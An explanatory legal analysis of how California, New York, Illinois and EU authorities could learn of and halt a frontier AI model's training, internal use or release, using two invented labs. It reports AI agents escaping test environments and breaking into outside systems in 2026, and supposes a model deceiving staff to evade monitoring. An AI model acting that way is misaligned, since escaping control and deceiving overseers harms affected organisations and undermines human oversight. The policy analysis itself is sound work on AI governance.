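# Powers of AI regulators to stop a frontier model's training or release

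## What stopping a frontier model means, and which authorities might do it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, trained with a very large amount of computing power. Three laws bind the companies that build such models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of these models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

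California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. New York's definition has nearly the same wording.

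An official who sees an incident like that coming will want to stop the model, not just punish the developer afterwards. It is not obvious whether she can, because "stopping a model" may mean stopping any of three different decisions, and seven authorities on two continents hold the powers that might do it.

### How a model comes about, and where one could stop it

A model begins as a very long list of more or less random numbers, called weights. During a training run, many thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model predicts that data well. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months.

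The result is still rough, so the developer trains it further. In fine-tuning, the developer uses smaller sets of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of a report by an international group of scientists, improvements in capability increasingly come from refinement after the original training. The two state laws also count the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the size of the model. A "training run" therefore has no clear end, and an official who orders a halt to training has to specify which training the order covers.

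At some point during development, the company's own staff start testing the model and working with it. The company may eventually release it, either by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers use the model over the internet, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

Of the three decisions an authority might want to stop, the first is starting the training run, which is also the easiest to undo. If the run is halted, the developer loses some money and time and is left with a partly trained model that it can keep or delete. Nobody outside the developer has used the model yet. But before training, nobody knows with any confidence what the model will be able to do, so the official has to argue from the size of the planned run and from what earlier models did.

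Internal use is harder to reverse. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a book chapter on how far the EU law reaches, describes it as a developer making a model available within the company instead of releasing it publicly. Such use has lasting effects even if outsiders see no sign of it. Code the model wrote remains in the company's systems, possibly in the software that will train the next model. If the model had internet access, it may have acted on other people's computers. More staff and more machines have access to the weights, which gives thieves more ways to steal them. Switching the model off reverses none of this, though the developer can at least search its own systems for the consequences.

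A model is harder to stop after its release. If it runs on the developer's servers, the company can still cut off access, but it cannot take back what users have already made with the model, and every business that built a product on it suddenly loses that product. If the company published the weights, people around the world have their own copies, and an order addressed to the developer does not affect those copies.

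So the official faces an awkward trade. The earlier she acts, the more a halt achieves and the less she can prove.

The two state laws cover these decisions unevenly. Under both, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for development or evaluation. A company that uses a model only internally has therefore not deployed it. Both laws nevertheless require a large frontier developer (annual revenue above 500 million dollars) to publish a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the two laws as the most explicit attempts to deal with internal use among those it analyses.

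Neither law's list of ten topics for the framework includes the decision to begin training. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a means of full shutdown in place before initial training began, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The legislature left those duties out when it took up the subject again a year later.

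### Four kinds of power

People speak loosely of a regulator "blocking" something, and the word covers legal powers that work in very different ways.

A new drug needs prior approval, which means the manufacturer may not sell it until the regulator permits it. The manufacturer has to show that the drug is safe and that it works. If the regulator does nothing, the drug cannot be sold.

None of the three main laws requires prior approval for a frontier model. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest in its wording. Section 1428, as the New York State Senate prints it, forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and some people to contact. The section gives the state no power to turn a company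 away because its model is dangerous, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing.

With an urgent temporary order, by contrast, the activity is lawful until a court or authority intervenes. Suppose bulldozers are due tomorrow morning at an old house that may be a protected building. A judge can order the owner to wait for a proper hearing without first deciding whether the law protects the house. It is enough that the claim looks plausible and that the demolition could not be undone. A court order of this kind is a form of injunction, and EU lawyers call it an interim measure when an authority makes the order itself.

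In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provided for interim measures by the European Commission against the developer of a general-purpose AI model, expressly including keeping the model off the market. The Commission needs both grounds of urgency, such as a risk of serious damage to health, and a prima facie finding (one that holds on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has infringed the AI Act.

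A car recall is a corrective order made after a finding. An authority investigates, concludes that the brakes are faulty, and makes the manufacturer call the cars in. This order has a stronger basis than the one that held up the bulldozers, but it comes later, because the investigation takes time and the cars stay on the road until it ends. The closest equivalent for AI models is in the AI Act. *Article 93*, as published on the European Commission's service desk, says the Commission may request that a developer restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it.

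A law can also penalize an act after it has taken place, as a speeding ticket does, rather than stop it. SB 53 is enforced through civil penalties, which a court can impose without a criminal conviction.

A penalty can deter a developer from releasing a model, but it leaves the decision with the developer. A developer that expects a heavy fine may postpone a release without being ordered to, just as drivers slow down when they expect a camera. But it may also decide that the release is worth the fine, as a driver who is late for an important flight may decide that speeding is worth the ticket.

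The four powers also differ in whom delay favours. Only prior approval makes the company wait while the regulator decides. Under the other three, the company may carry on in the meantime, which is a considerable advantage when releasing a model takes an afternoon.

### The authorities

Under California's SB 53, developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, reports of critical safety incidents (serious model-related events defined in the law) and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under the law. Neither office has the task of judging whether a model is safe enough. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

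New York divides the work similarly. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, receives the filings and can write detailed rules. It is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The state's Attorney General sues for penalties. Both are still assembling staff. DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), although existing department staff were already working on the law. The Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Spangler also reported that Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", though the RAISE Act contains no such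 requirement.

The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, has the widest set of tools of any body covered here. The Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists requests for information, access to a model for testing, demands that a developer reduce risks, fines, and requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the same page, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are conversations with developers about how they meet their duties, and uses its formal powers when talking is not sufficient. Limited staffing may also lead the office to favor dialogue. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit for the most capable models as small and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to bring the staff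 supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

The last two authorities on the list are US federal agencies, and both would have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission protects consumers and competition, and can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The Commerce Department administers export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go abroad or into foreign hands. A June 2026 order based on those rules took two of the developer Anthropic's models offline.

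### Four conditions for a halt

Drug regulators seldom have to worry about hearing of a new drug too late, because manufacturers must apply for approval before selling it. By contrast, a developer may train or release a frontier model unless an official intervenes, and the intervention works only if four conditions all hold at once.

To stop a model, a regulator has to know about it in time, and laws differ considerably on when developers must disclose one. California and New York require a developer to publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment, so a company can comply by releasing both at the same time. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, which can be long before outsiders would otherwise hear of the model.

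The law also has to cover the decision to train or release the model. In California and New York, a model below the law's threshold of computing power is outside the rules, however worrying it may be. The EU also has a threshold, but the Commission can designate a model below it as one with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models. Even when a law covers the developer, it may not cover a particular decision. Most of the EU duties are tied to placing a model on the market, which means first supplying it in the Union, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats it as an open question whether the Act applies to a model that never leaves the company.

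Next, the law has to permit an order to stop. This is the easiest point to get wrong, because a duty on developers can be mistaken for a power to halt them. A statute can require a developer to assess a danger, record the assessment and send it to the state, yet provide only for a fine if the developer skips a step. A developer that takes every step and then releases a dangerous model may have broken no rule.

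Finally, the order has to stay in force and work in practice. The developer can challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it until the case is decided. The developer can also comply where the order applies and release the model elsewhere. If the weights are already public, the developer can comply fully while existing copies stay in circulation.

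## Checking whether the law covers the developer and the decision

A developer that no law covers does not have to tell an authority anything, so the official should determine whether a law applies before she considers timing. This section and later ones use two invented companies as examples.

Lab A works only in California, and its founder controls it. Last year it took in $200 million from contract work unrelated to its own model. It has trained that model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and has released nothing. Lab B took in $60 billion and sells its models in the United States and Europe.

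### Thresholds and dates

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classifies developers by computing power and then by revenue. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

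Affiliates include companies under common control. If Lab A's founder controlled one other company, a shipping firm with revenue of 400 million dollars, their combined revenue would exceed the limit and Lab A would be a large frontier developer. Under the calendar-year rule, a start-up whose revenue passes the limit in February stays in the lighter category until the following January.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a model and must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report, and regularly send the office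 summaries of the risks from internal use. The civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so if Lab A hid an incident from the state, it would break the law, but the Attorney General could not sue for a penalty under SB 53.

New York uses the same two thresholds and requires the same framework and transparency report, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But its law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, and it exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. Lab A has no staff or customers in New York, so the law doesn't cover it. SB 53 has no express geographic limit, so it may reach developers outside California, as Morrison Foerster points out.

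Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. Lab A's model exceeds this threshold thirty times over. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, but *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a developer may argue that its model does not. The Commission may also consider factors other than computing power, such as a model's benchmark results and its reach in the EU market.

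New York's law is the only one of the three not yet in force. Until 1 January 2027, the state can hire staff and write rules but has no duties to enforce.

Models that were on the EU market before the duties began in August 2025 have extra time to comply, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). This will seldom help a developer facing an order to stop, because the model will usually be new. The EU's delay of parts of the AI Act will not help either, because the rules for general-purpose models kept their date. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

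### Release

All three laws cover a release more clearly than any earlier decision. In California and New York, the transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model. Under California's SB 53, a model can be deployed without a public launch, so Lab A would have to publish the report even if it sold its model privately to a single bank. But it could give the model to outside testers without publishing anything.

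The AI Act ties its duties to placing a model on the market, which means first making it available on the Union market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines these terms. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free chatbot counts. On the ordinary reading, a model that its developer offers only to Americans has not been placed on the Union market.

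A developer cannot get round this by selling only a product with the model inside. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system on the market or into service. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs in front of the Act's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article.)

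### Internal use

Both state laws explicitly mention internal use, but nearly all their requirements for it apply only to large frontier developers. Lab B must cover internal use in its safety framework and send both states summaries of its risk assessments. Lab A only has to report critical safety incidents. In three of the four kinds of incident that SB 53 lists, someone has already been harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

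The AI Act is less explicit about internal use. Under recital 97, the duties should not apply to a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and people's rights are not affected. This exemption would be unnecessary if the duties never applied to internal use, so presumably they sometimes do. Lab B would have trouble claiming the exemption for a model that maintains the software behind its chatbot. Lab A could claim it more easily because it sells nothing that depends on its model.

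Pistillo offers two arguments for covering more than that. The first is that "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity" can include use in the developer's own business. The Commission's guidelines support this reading by listing use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But Pistillo concedes that it strains the natural meaning of the phrase. It would also leave almost no difference between placing on the market and the Act's other trigger, putting into service, which expressly includes a developer's own use. The Act applies putting into service to AI systems and does not mention it for general-purpose models.

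He finds his second argument more persuasive. Staff rarely use the bare model, and instead use a system such as a coding agent, which combines the model with software that lets it read files and run programs. The agent is an AI system, and the developer puts it into service when its staff start using it. Under recital 97, the model inside the agent then counts as placed on the market.

This argument relies heavily on one recital, and the lab's own use of the system has to take place "in the Union". Lab B's engineers in Paris would meet that condition, but Lab A's engineers in California would not. The Act also covers systems outside the EU if someone uses their output inside it, so Lab A might still be covered if a European branch worked with the agent's results.

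A developer might argue that its internal model falls under Article 2(6), which excludes models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. But recital 25 distinguishes this from product-oriented research, and Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law to tell them apart. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it treats scaling up a production process as product research, even in a pilot plant. By analogy, a company that uses its best model to build its next commercial one is doing product research and cannot rely on Article 2(6). Lab A has a better claim to be doing scientific research, but it would have to show that its model has no other purpose.

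### Training and testing

SB 53 covers a company from the first day of a training run if the company intends to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount, so on a literal reading, Lab A was a frontier developer halfway through the run but did not yet have a frontier model. The duty to report incidents concerns a developer's frontier models, so it might not have applied to an accident at that stage. The whistleblower rules avoid this gap because they refer to foundation models of any size.

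Starting a training run triggers no duty under SB 53. In New York, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file before it starts the run, but the statement does not describe the run.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Under Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models apply once a model is on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. Taken alone, these provisions put a training run outside the Act.

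The Commission takes the wider view that the duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, starting with the large pre-training run (the long first stage of training), according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), another law firm's summary. The Commission also told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

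The two positions are compatible when judged by what eventually happens to the model. If Lab B trains a model and sells it in Europe a year later, it should have been assessing the risks all along, and the Commission can hold any gaps against it. If Lab B instead abandons the model, on the narrow reading it never had any duties for that model. But nobody can be sure during the training run which will happen. An official who wants to stop the run would have to rely on duties that may depend on a future release, and Lab B could truthfully say it had not decided whether to release anything.

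### Models that escape from a test

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases where its models had gained access to other organisations' systems. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office has asked them for information but has not found an infringement, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

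Lawyers doubt that the Act applies, arguing that its research exemption covers testing, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official cited in Punto Informatico partly agreed, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

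Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier took a similar position in the New Indian Express article *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, disagreed with him in the same article. They said the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase".

The lawyers' reading follows the text closely. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and an escape does not put a model on the market. "Making available" means supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face when its agent broke in.

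The Commission's best argument rests on an exception to the exclusion, which Hardwareluxx also mentions. Tests under real-world conditions remain within the Act, and an agent that attacks a working company's servers is certainly acting under such conditions. But the phrase more naturally describes a test that a developer chose to run outside the laboratory, and neither company chose to do that.

The official's other condition, an effect on the EU market, has less support in the text. A model's impact on the internal market is one of the criteria for classifying it as a model with systemic risk, which is a separate question from whether the Act applies to it.

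The exclusion also ends when a model goes on sale. If Lab B tests a model that its European customers already use, and the model escapes, Lab B cannot claim that the testing came before release. The hard cases are therefore unreleased models, and the Hugging Face incident involved one. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) cites OpenAI's technical report, in which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. She argues that companies cannot assume such models are out of scope. If OpenAI's staff in Europe were already working with the model, Pistillo's argument about systems put into service would give the Commission a second basis for applying the law.

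The lawyers seem to have the stronger argument, though, when nobody has released the model or put it to use. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that there was no clear consensus, and he described the Act as "product legislation". Such legislation is awkward to apply to a product that gets out before anyone has offered it for sale.

Even if the Commission prevails, its reading gives little help to an official who wants to act before a model does damage. Its official said in October that the Act starts to apply when the escaped model affects the EU market, by which time there is already damage. That is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement a month earlier that the duties apply from the start of pre-training. Perhaps the Commission means that the duties exist during testing but that it will not enforce them until something goes wrong.

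### Which duties bind Lab A and Lab B

The table shows how the two labs stand once New York's law is in force.

| Duty | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | No, its revenue is too low | Yes |
| Regular summaries of internal-use risks (California, New York) | No | Yes |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | In California, if it ever deploys the model | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
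| Reports of critical safety incidents (California, New York) | In California | Yes |
| Disclosure statement (New York) | No | Yes |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Probably none while the model stays in California | Yes for models on sale in the EU, disputed for the rest |

Lab A has used three times as much computing power as the American threshold. It could still start a larger training run and give the resulting model to all its staff without showing a risk assessment to any authority. The heavier state duties do not apply because its revenue is too low, and the EU's do not apply because it has no product there.

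Most companies could not keep a frontier model in-house for long, because training one is expensive and outside investors will eventually want something to sell. A founder who controls the company and can pay for the computing power can keep the model in-house for as long as he likes.

The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem. In SB 53's findings, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

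## Learning of a training run or release in time

Lab B owes documents to officials on two continents, but most of them are not due until after it has acted. The table lists them in the order they arise during a model's life. It includes Illinois, where Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026 that is modelled largely on California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, though some of its duties start a year later.

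| Stage | What the developer supplies | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work on a model | Disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | State office | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| At all times | Safety framework (California, New York, Illinois from 2028) | The public | Changes within 30 days |
| Training | Notice that the model meets the EU threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of knowing that it will |
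| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments (all three states) | State office, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Release | Transparency report (all three states) | The public | By the moment of release |
| Release | Model report (EU Code of Practice) | AI Office | By the moment of release, in some cases up to 15 working days later |
| After an incident | Incident report | State office or AI Office | California 15 days, New York and Illinois 72 hours, EU Code of Practice 2 to 15 days |
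| After a yearly audit | Redacted audit report (Illinois from 2028) | The public, the state agency and the Attorney General | Within 30 days of the developer receiving it |

To see how these deadlines work, suppose Lab B starts a training run on 1 March 2027. The run lasts 90 days and uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Staff begin using the model on 5 July, and the lab plans to release it on 20 September.

### The training run

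Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. At an even pace, Lab B's run passes that threshold after three days, a thirtieth of its length. The notice is therefore due around 17 March at the latest, with ten weeks of training still to go.

The notification is probably due sooner. Developers reserve the chips before they begin a run of this size, and according to recital 112 of the Act, they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. If Lab B settled the size of the run in January, the two-week deadline arguably passed before the run began.

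The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it doesn't have to give a release date. The official learns that a very large run is under way and who is responsible for it, which is enough for her to make a formal request for information. Lab B could still rely on the narrow reading of the Act.

The three state laws contain no equivalent. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register the company rather than each training run or release. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form, a developer must renew its disclosure statement every two years, or earlier if a model changes owner or the information in the statement changes materially. Lab B could therefore file its statement in January 2027 and start several training runs before it had to file again. Illinois requires renewal every year. The official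 gets a public list of developers and the names of three contacts for each.

New York could ask for more without a new statute. The RAISE Act authorises DIGIT to consider additional reporting or publication requirements where they would help safety and transparency. DIGIT might therefore try to write a rule requiring developers to tell it, in confidence, about large training runs or planned releases. A developer would object that the legislature deliberately let companies publish their report on the day of release, and that an agency cannot require a month's notice instead. This objection is weaker against a confidential notice to DIGIT than against a publication rule, because the Act sets no date for such a notice, but DIGIT would still have to overcome it.

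An official can also read Lab B's safety framework on the company's website at any time. It lists the capabilities Lab B treats as dangerous and what the company has promised to do when a model shows them. But a framework contains general rules and no dates, and it can change. A developer has 30 days after making a material change to publish it with the reasons, so Lab B could relax a rule on 1 September, release the model on 20 September and publish the change on 1 October.

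### Internal use and release

Suppose that at the end of each quarter Lab B sends the states a summary of the risks from internal use, and that it finishes assessing its new model on 3 July. It has already sent the June summary, and the next one is due on 30 September, ten days after the release. So although the lab finishes the assessment well before the release, the states don't receive it in time.

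In California, a developer may replace the three-month schedule with "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, DIGIT has to agree to the change.

The summaries may also fail to reach anyone who could use them. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not cover the summaries. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. In New York, DIGIT may forward the summaries to other authorities and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

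To learn of the release itself, the states rely on the transparency report, which Lab B can publish on 20 September along with the model. The report must include the release date, which is already public by then. Its summary of Lab B's risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part matters more to officials. The company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must keep the full text for five years, but neither state law requires it to send that text to the state.

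A substantially modified version of an existing model also needs a new report. But the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need one, and describes how it decides in its own framework. So an official who follows the reports may miss a series of smaller updates, even if together they change the model considerably.

The EU equivalent is the model report under the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The report describes the model's systemic risks and explains why the developer considers them acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Unlike the American reports, the model report goes to the regulator and is unredacted, but it is due only when the model reaches the market. A signatory acting in good faith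 can take up to 15 more working days if it first submits an interim version.

### Warnings from employees

People inside Lab B will know about the September release weeks before any of these documents arrive. SB 53 bars every frontier developer, large or small, from punishing certain employees for passing on what they know, and from using contracts or company rules to silence them.

The protection covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For example, a safety tester at Lab B might see alarming results on 13 September, a week before the release. He may disclose information if he has reasonable cause to believe that it shows either a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The first ground is more useful because a lab can release a dangerous model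 without violating SB 53.

The employee can take the information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with safety duties and the authority to investigate. He can also use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. The list of recipients omits the press and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office collects the incident reports and the summaries.

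An engineer who trains the model and notices the same results has less protection, because risk is not part of her job. SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower statute, which protects employees who report violations of the law. But if Lab B has filed every document correctly, the danger she reports may not involve a violation, so the statute may not protect her.

Lab A's founder could exploit the same definition. The section also applies to small developers, but it would protect none of Lab A's employees if he made nobody responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents.

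Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous warnings, and a good-faith belief is enough to use it. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. Its officers and directors must see the warnings and responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone a warning accuses. On that timetable, the tester's first update could arrive in mid-October. SB 53 doesn't require him to try the internal channel first, and with a week to go he would be unwise to wait for it.

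If Lab B dismisses him, he can sue. He must show that his warning more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. Lab B must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. If he wins, the court can make Lab B pay his lawyers.

The tester doesn't have to wait for the judgment either. A court can grant a temporary injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe that Lab B has broken the rule, and it must consider whether his treatment would frighten colleagues into silence. The injunction stays in force while Lab B appeals. It can keep him in his job, but the court cannot use it to delay the model he warned about, and SB 53 provides for no other injunction.

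Morrison Foerster notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. Employees in New York depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to all industries and covers both illegal conduct and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's whistleblower section and adds the state's emergency management agency to the recipients of reports, but it leaves out the shifted burden of proof and the injunction. It also exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public disclosure, although the whistleblower rules are in section 20. This is presumably a drafting error, but employees might hesitate to rely on the exemption.

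In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to infringements of the Act. The directive protects workers whatever their job, so an engineer would have the same protection as a tester. It covers reports of breaches of law rather than of danger as such, but this matters less in Europe because the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks. Failing to address a grave risk will therefore usually be an infringement.

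An employee's warning could reach an official within hours, before a release. The tester could ring the hotline on the evening of 13 September and give the state a week's notice that no document would have given it. But officials can't count on such a warning, because it depends on one person who has seen the evidence, recognises what it means, is willing to risk a career, and happens to have the right job. The warning may also be incomplete, because a tester who saw one set of results may not know what the company has done about them since.

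### Audits

An outside auditor with access to the company's files might be a more dependable source than an employee who is nervous about reporting. From January 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may require security measures, such as banning copying or having the auditor read the files on its premises.

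The auditor examines whether the company has substantially followed the law's requirements, including its own safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. The auditor does not test whether a model is dangerous, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass.

The audit may also come too late for an official who wants to stop a training run or release. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Once the report is ready, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If an auditor discovered that the developer was about to skip a promised test, the Act would not require the auditor to warn the state. The finding would appear in the report, which might come out after the release. It could still help with the next model, since an official who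 knew that the developer had skipped tests before would have reason to doubt its later assurances.

California adopted two laws on the subject in September 2026. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes one of them, SB 813, as the country's first framework for independent assessments of AI risk. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to work out how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. But under section 8898.4, no developer has to hire one, or undergo an audit, as a condition of developing or operating a model in the state.

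The designated auditors report to the agency and the Legislature every year on their own methods, governance and funding, so the official would not learn about any particular model from these reports. A voluntary audit can help a developer in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

The companion law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists as chapter 178 of the year's statutes, concerns the registration of AI auditors. CIO Dive describes it as a state registry with standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The registry may make later audit duties easier to introduce, because the state will know whom it can trust with them, but the state won't learn from it what Lab B is planning for 20 September.

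### Incident reports and the summer of 2026

An incident report follows the incident, but it may still reach the regulator before the model is released. Suppose Lab B discovers on 10 September that its new model, due for release on 20 September, has been deceiving staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that qualifies as a critical safety incident. California gives the lab 15 days to report, so the report may arrive as late as 25 September, five days after the release. New York gives it 72 hours, so the report is due by 13 September, a week before the release.

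New York's reporting period can also start sooner. It begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whereas California's begins when the developer discovers the incident. Both states shorten the period to 24 hours if the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That warning goes to whichever authority suits the danger, which may be the police rather than the office that handles AI.

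California might stop receiving the reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent, and a developer that opts for that rule satisfies SB 53 by following it, even if it doesn't require any report to California. New York's legislature requires developers to send DIGIT a copy of the federal report at the same time.

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

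The escapes from test environments in 2026 tested these rules. On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) carried an agency report that developers must tell the EU about incidents immediately. A month later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent reports, but that the Commission lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

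By 6 November the Commission had therefore sent both companies further questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* lists them: how many incidents there had been, what kind had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since. The Commission was still asking for this basic information four months after the attack on Hugging Face. A Californian official might have to ask the same questions, because SB 53 requires four items in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A company could provide all four without explaining what it had changed.

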